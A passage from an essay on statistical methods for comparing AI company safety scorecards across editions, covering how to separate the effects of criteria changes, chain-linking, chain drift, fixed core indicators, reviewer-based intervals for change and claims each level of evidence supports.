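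Separating the effects of more causes requires more scores. To also separate the effect of a new panel, a publisher would need the old and new panels to grade both sets of evidence under both sets of criteria. That makes eight scores per company, with each effect averaged over the six possible orders of changing the evidence, criteria and panel.

Averaging becomes misleading when the two orders disagree about the direction. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, examined a method that economists use to split the gap between two groups, such as men's and women's wages. They applied it to deaths among intensive-care patients with moderately raised heart rates, where men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. The split depends on which group serves as the reference:

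| Reference group | Part explained by condition on admission | Part left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Women | +2.1 points | +1.4 points |
| Men | −0.7 points | +4.2 points |

Men seem to have arrived in worse condition when women are the reference, but in slightly better condition when men are, although the second figure is too close to zero to be conclusive. The average, +0.7, does not show this disagreement.

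Such reversals were common in the study. Across 139 subsets of the patients, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with the simplest model and in 76 with the most complex. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level. Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both directions.

The same advice applies to scorecards. If a company gained 6 points on the old criteria and lost 4 on the new ones, an average gain of 1 point would describe neither result. The publisher should report that whether the company improved depends on the criteria, and explain which indicators caused the difference.

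In all these calculations, "practice effect" means the effect of new evidence, so the split still can't tell better conduct from better disclosure.

### Chain-linking and chain drift

Sometimes a publisher can't score old evidence under new criteria, because the documents are gone or the criteria cover things nobody asked about at the time. Price statisticians have a similar problem when they change the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. The IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series* advises updating the weights at least once every five years and explains how to join the new series to the old one.

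The usual solution is to calculate both baskets' indices for one overlap period and join the series there. Suppose the old basket's index is 120 in the overlap month, and the new basket's index starts at 100 that month and is 105 a year later. The linked index for that later month is then 120 × 105 ÷ 100 = 126. Linking uses only the growth of each index, so the two can have different levels in the overlap month.

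In the scorecard example, the new edition can serve as the overlap, since the same evidence scored 66 on the old criteria and 50 on the new ones. The publisher can use either the ratio or the difference between those scores to put the old 60 on the new scale:

ratio link = 60 × 50 ÷ 66 = 45.5

difference link = 60 − (66 − 50) = 44

| Method | Old score on the new scale | Improvement to 50 |
|---|---|---|
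| Ratio link | 45.5 | 4.5 |
| Difference link | 44 | 6 |
| Re-scoring | 45 | 5 |

The ratio link assumes that the new criteria lower every score by the same percentage, here about 24%, while the difference link assumes they lower every score by the same number of points, here 16. The score for the old evidence actually fell by 15 points, or 25%, so both links come close, and the ratio link happens to be closer.

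Neither link uses information about how the old evidence scores under the new criteria. The ratio link carries over the 10% gain on the old criteria, and the difference link carries over the 6-point gain. Suppose re-scoring had given the old evidence 52 instead of 45. The company would then have got worse under the new criteria, from 52 to 50, but both links would still show the same improvement as before. Publishers should therefore re-score the old evidence if they have it, and use a link only if they don't.

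Scores also have limits that price indices lack, and converted scores can fall outside them. Converting a new score of 80 to the old scale by ratio gives 80 × 66 ÷ 50 = 105.6 out of 100. Converting an old score of 10 to the new scale by difference gives 10 − (66 − 50) = −6.

A series with many links can drift away from the result of a direct comparison between its first and last periods. Statisticians call this chain drift. *Chain drift in the Chained Consumer Price Index*, a study from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, gives a simple example. Two goods account for equal shares of spending, and each one's price alternates between $1 and $2. If one doubles while the other halves, the average of the two price ratios is:

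(2 + ½) ÷ 2 = 1.25

The index therefore shows 25% inflation. In the next period, the prices swap back and the index shows another 25%. After two periods the chained index is up 56%, although both prices are back where they started.

The amount of drift depends heavily on the formula. The geometric mean of 2 and ½ is 1, so an index that used it would show no inflation in either period. The Bureau's chained index uses a weighted formula of this type, and by the study's estimate, drift added only 0.11% to its measured price change. An index chained monthly with an older arithmetic formula drifted substantially.

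A scorecard can drift in the same way. Suppose a company drops a safety practice worth 10 points. The publisher then revises the criteria so that the practice is worth 4 points, and the company restores it. The linked series now shows the company 6 points below its starting level, although its practices are the same as at the start. If the company had instead adopted the practice at 10 points and dropped it at 4, the series would show a gain of 6 points.

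The Bureau measures drift by adding the first period's data again at the end of the series and checking whether the chained index returns to its starting value. A scorecard publisher could do the same with an old file. Every few years, it could also compare the first and latest editions directly on one set of criteria.

A chained price index keeps up with what people buy, but a fixed basket gives more consistent long-term comparisons. Publishers of AI scorecards face a similar choice, because new risks keep appearing and readers still want to know what has changed since the first edition.

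### A procedure for revising the criteria

The publisher should settle the method before it knows the results, to prevent selective checking. It should set out the new criteria, weights, grade boundaries and roster in a dated document, along with the comparison it will use for its headline. If it finds a mistake during scoring, it can correct the mistake and publish the results with and without the correction.

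This would fit existing timetables. The Future of Life Institute sent out its 2026 survey on 20 April and gave reviewers the evidence on 3 June, so a document released in early April would have preceded both. A publisher worried that companies will hastily write policies to match new criteria could deposit the document with an outside organisation and release it when scoring starts.

The publisher should divide the criteria into a core that stays fixed for several editions and a module that can change freely. It should then report a core score alongside the full score and use only the core score for trends. When Doing Business was under investigation, its auditors proposed a similar stable series. For the AI Safety Index, reviewers could give two grades in Current Harms, one for the seven older indicators and one for all nine.

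Keeping the core fixed requires keeping the evidence used to grade each indicator the same, as well as the indicator's name. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute retained its indicator on outside safety testing but added survey questions about each tester's financial ties to the company, governance ties and commercial dependence on it. The answers are useful, but they could lower the grade of a company whose testing had not changed. To protect the core, the institute could have asked reviewers to grade the answers to the old questions before showing them the new ones.

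A fixed yes-or-no indicator can also miss a decline in disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives the example of AI21 Labs, which in 2024 reported training its model on 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. In 2025 it reported about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. The later answer is less precise, but the change did not affect the score. Publishers should compare the wording of core answers as well as the points.

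When the core has to change, the publisher should score one edition under both versions, as the testers did with their bridge study. Scoring the previous edition both ways too would provide all four numbers needed for the split. Some new questions will have no answers in the old evidence. For example, a company may have said nothing about synthetic data in 2024 only because nobody asked. For those questions, the publisher should leave the old score blank and start a new series.

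A trend claim about the industry should also rest on the same companies in each edition. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the Future of Life Institute chose companies for its July 2026 edition, but the institute kept it for one more round. If DeepSeek leaves the next edition and every other score stays the same, the average will rise from 1.27 to 1.38. The publisher should therefore first give the average for companies that appear in both editions, then the average for the full roster.

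Some graders should stay from one edition to the next, because their grades make changes much easier to measure. Suppose the same five reviewers grade a company in both editions:

| Reviewer | Earlier grade | Later grade | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D- (0.7) | D (1.0) | +0.3 |
| 2 | D (1.0) | C- (1.7) | +0.7 |
| 3 | C (2.0) | C (2.0) | 0 |
| 4 | C (2.0) | C+ (2.3) | +0.3 |
| 5 | B (3.0) | A- (3.7) | +0.7 |
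| Average | 1.74 | 2.14 | +0.40 |

The reviewers disagree widely about how good the company is. If an analyst treated the two columns as scores from different panels, the 95% interval for the change would run from about −1.0 to +1.8, which includes both a large fall and a large rise. But no reviewer thought the company had got worse, and the interval calculated from the five reviewers' individual changes runs from 0.03 to 0.77.

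Publishing an interval for each edition's score would hide this result, because the two intervals overlap almost completely. Readers need an interval for the change itself. The publisher can calculate it without revealing who gave which grade.

That interval covers only disagreement between reviewers. An analyst can add Monte Carlo runs that cover both editions to include the choice of weights and formula, as was done for the Technology Achievement Index. The COINr guide, *Sensitivity analysis*, recommends starting with a few key assumptions, since a small number often cause most of the spread.

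Keeping the same reviewers doesn't keep scores comparable if they all become stricter. The publisher can check for this by mixing some old files in with the new ones and having reviewers grade them without seeing the original grades. Suppose six old files averaged 1.9 the first time and average 1.7 now. The panel has apparently become stricter by 0.2, so if a company's score fell by 0.3, perhaps only 0.1 of that drop reflects a change in the company.

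Six files can reveal a large shift but not a small one. If the differences between old and new grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of their average is 0.3 ÷ √6 ≈ 0.12. Reviewers will recognise many companies and models even with the names removed, but it matters more that they don't know the earlier grade.

All of this depends on a dated archive of the evidence, questionnaires, grading instructions, individual grades and original scores. The Future of Life Institute already publishes its grading sheets and the companies' survey answers with the index. If an AI system helped find the evidence, the publisher should also record the model and the instructions it was given.

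### What each level of evidence permits

A publisher that has completed only part of this procedure can still make a claim, as long as the wording matches the evidence:

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Two published scores under different criteria | "The scores are not comparable." |
| The old and new versions of one document | "The company dropped this commitment." |
| Scores for the fixed core in both editions | "The company scored higher on the indicators that did not change." |
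| The new edition under both sets of criteria, and the old edition under the old ones | "The company gained 6 points on the old criteria." |
| Both editions under both sets of criteria | "The company gained 5 points on the new criteria and 6 on the old." |
| The same, with a check for stricter or more lenient grading and an interval for the change that excludes zero | "The company's documented practices improved." |
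| The same, with outside confirmation that the company follows its documents | "The company's practices improved." |

Comparing two versions of a document requires no score and can be more useful than a trend in scores. Axios led its report on the July 2026 index with the news that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, a claim anyone can check against the companies' policies.

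A trend claim based on company documents should refer to "documented" practices, however good the statistics are. A company may publish an excellent whistleblowing policy and still punish an employee who uses it. Confirming that practices have changed requires evidence beyond the documents, such as interviews with staff or checks on whether outside testers received the access the company promised.

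No row in the table supports the claim that a company's AI has become less dangerous. A company may test its models more carefully than it did a year ago while building models that can do far more damage. A scorecard of practices can show better testing, but it doesn't measure whether the testing has kept up with the risk.

Claims of decline need the same evidence as claims of improvement. A claim that nothing changed needs an interval narrow enough to rule out any change that would matter. If the interval runs from −1.0 to +1.8, the publisher has failed to measure the change and shouldn't describe the company as stable.

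### Objections to holding criteria fixed

A scorecard whose criteria are all frozen goes out of date. An index that had kept its 2023 questions would have nothing on the protocols that AI agents use or on military contracts. With a fixed core and a changeable module, the module can cover new topics immediately. An indicator can move into the core after an edition or two, once the publisher knows that graders can apply it consistently.

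Gaming is harder to prevent. Companies that know the questions can learn to write answers that earn points, and a fixed core of questions gives them more time to learn. But if the questions change often, companies can still tailor their answers to each new version, and the tailoring is harder to detect without a stable series for comparison.

Scoring companies under both the old and new criteria is a partial check for gaming. If a company gains 10 points on the old criteria and none on new questions about the same practices, it may have learned the old checklist without changing much else. The new questions may also measure something different, so the publisher should examine the answers before accusing the company of gaming. A gain on questions the company had not seen is more convincing evidence of real improvement.

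Longer answers don't show improvement either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that disclosures had become wordier, partly because companies now explain why they withhold information. Anthropic gave the same statement, that the information was proprietary, for 27 of the 100 indicators. Graders might reward this extra text if they judge a long document by general impression, but not if they score specific facts.

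Workload is a serious problem for small teams. The transparency index took its researchers a year, and re-scoring the nine returning companies on the 91 indicators that changed would have added 819 judgements to the 1,300 in the 2025 edition. But scoring is only part of the work. The researchers did their initial scoring in July and August and spent much of the rest of the year designing indicators, collecting evidence and corresponding with companies. Re-scoring archived evidence would avoid most of the collection and correspondence.

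A team could also re-score a random sample of the changed indicators. Scoring thirty indicators for nine companies would require 270 judgements, about a fifth of the normal load. The sample would give a reasonable estimate of the revision's average effect, though not a precise correction for each company. An AI agent like the one the transparency researchers tested could reduce the work further, although experts would still have to check its findings.

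The AI Safety Index would have needed much less extra work because it added indicators in only one domain. Each reviewer of that domain would have had to give eight more grades, one for each returning company. A publisher can also save money by introducing several revisions together every two or three years. A publisher that can't afford any re-scoring can still tell readers that the scores are not comparable.

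Campaigners may object that uncertainty intervals weaken public pressure. "OpenAI falls to a C" is a better headline than "OpenAI's score did not clearly change", and a company with a bad grade can use the uncertainty as an excuse. Some real declines will also be too small to report with confidence after one edition.

But pressure based on noise gives companies little reason to improve. OpenAI received a downward arrow for losing 0.03 points, which one reviewer could have caused. A company that can lose a grade this way may reasonably put its effort into disputing the index instead of changing its practices. Intervals would probably not have prevented bad headlines about xAI or DeepSeek, because both lost more than half a point. If a company declines slowly, comparing its latest score with one from several editions earlier can show a loss that comparing consecutive editions could not establish.

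Publishers can also put pressure on companies without claiming a trend. For example, they can lead with the fact that a company has no published safety framework, which is true however its score has changed since the last edition. They can reserve words such as "improved" and "deteriorated" for changes they have measured.
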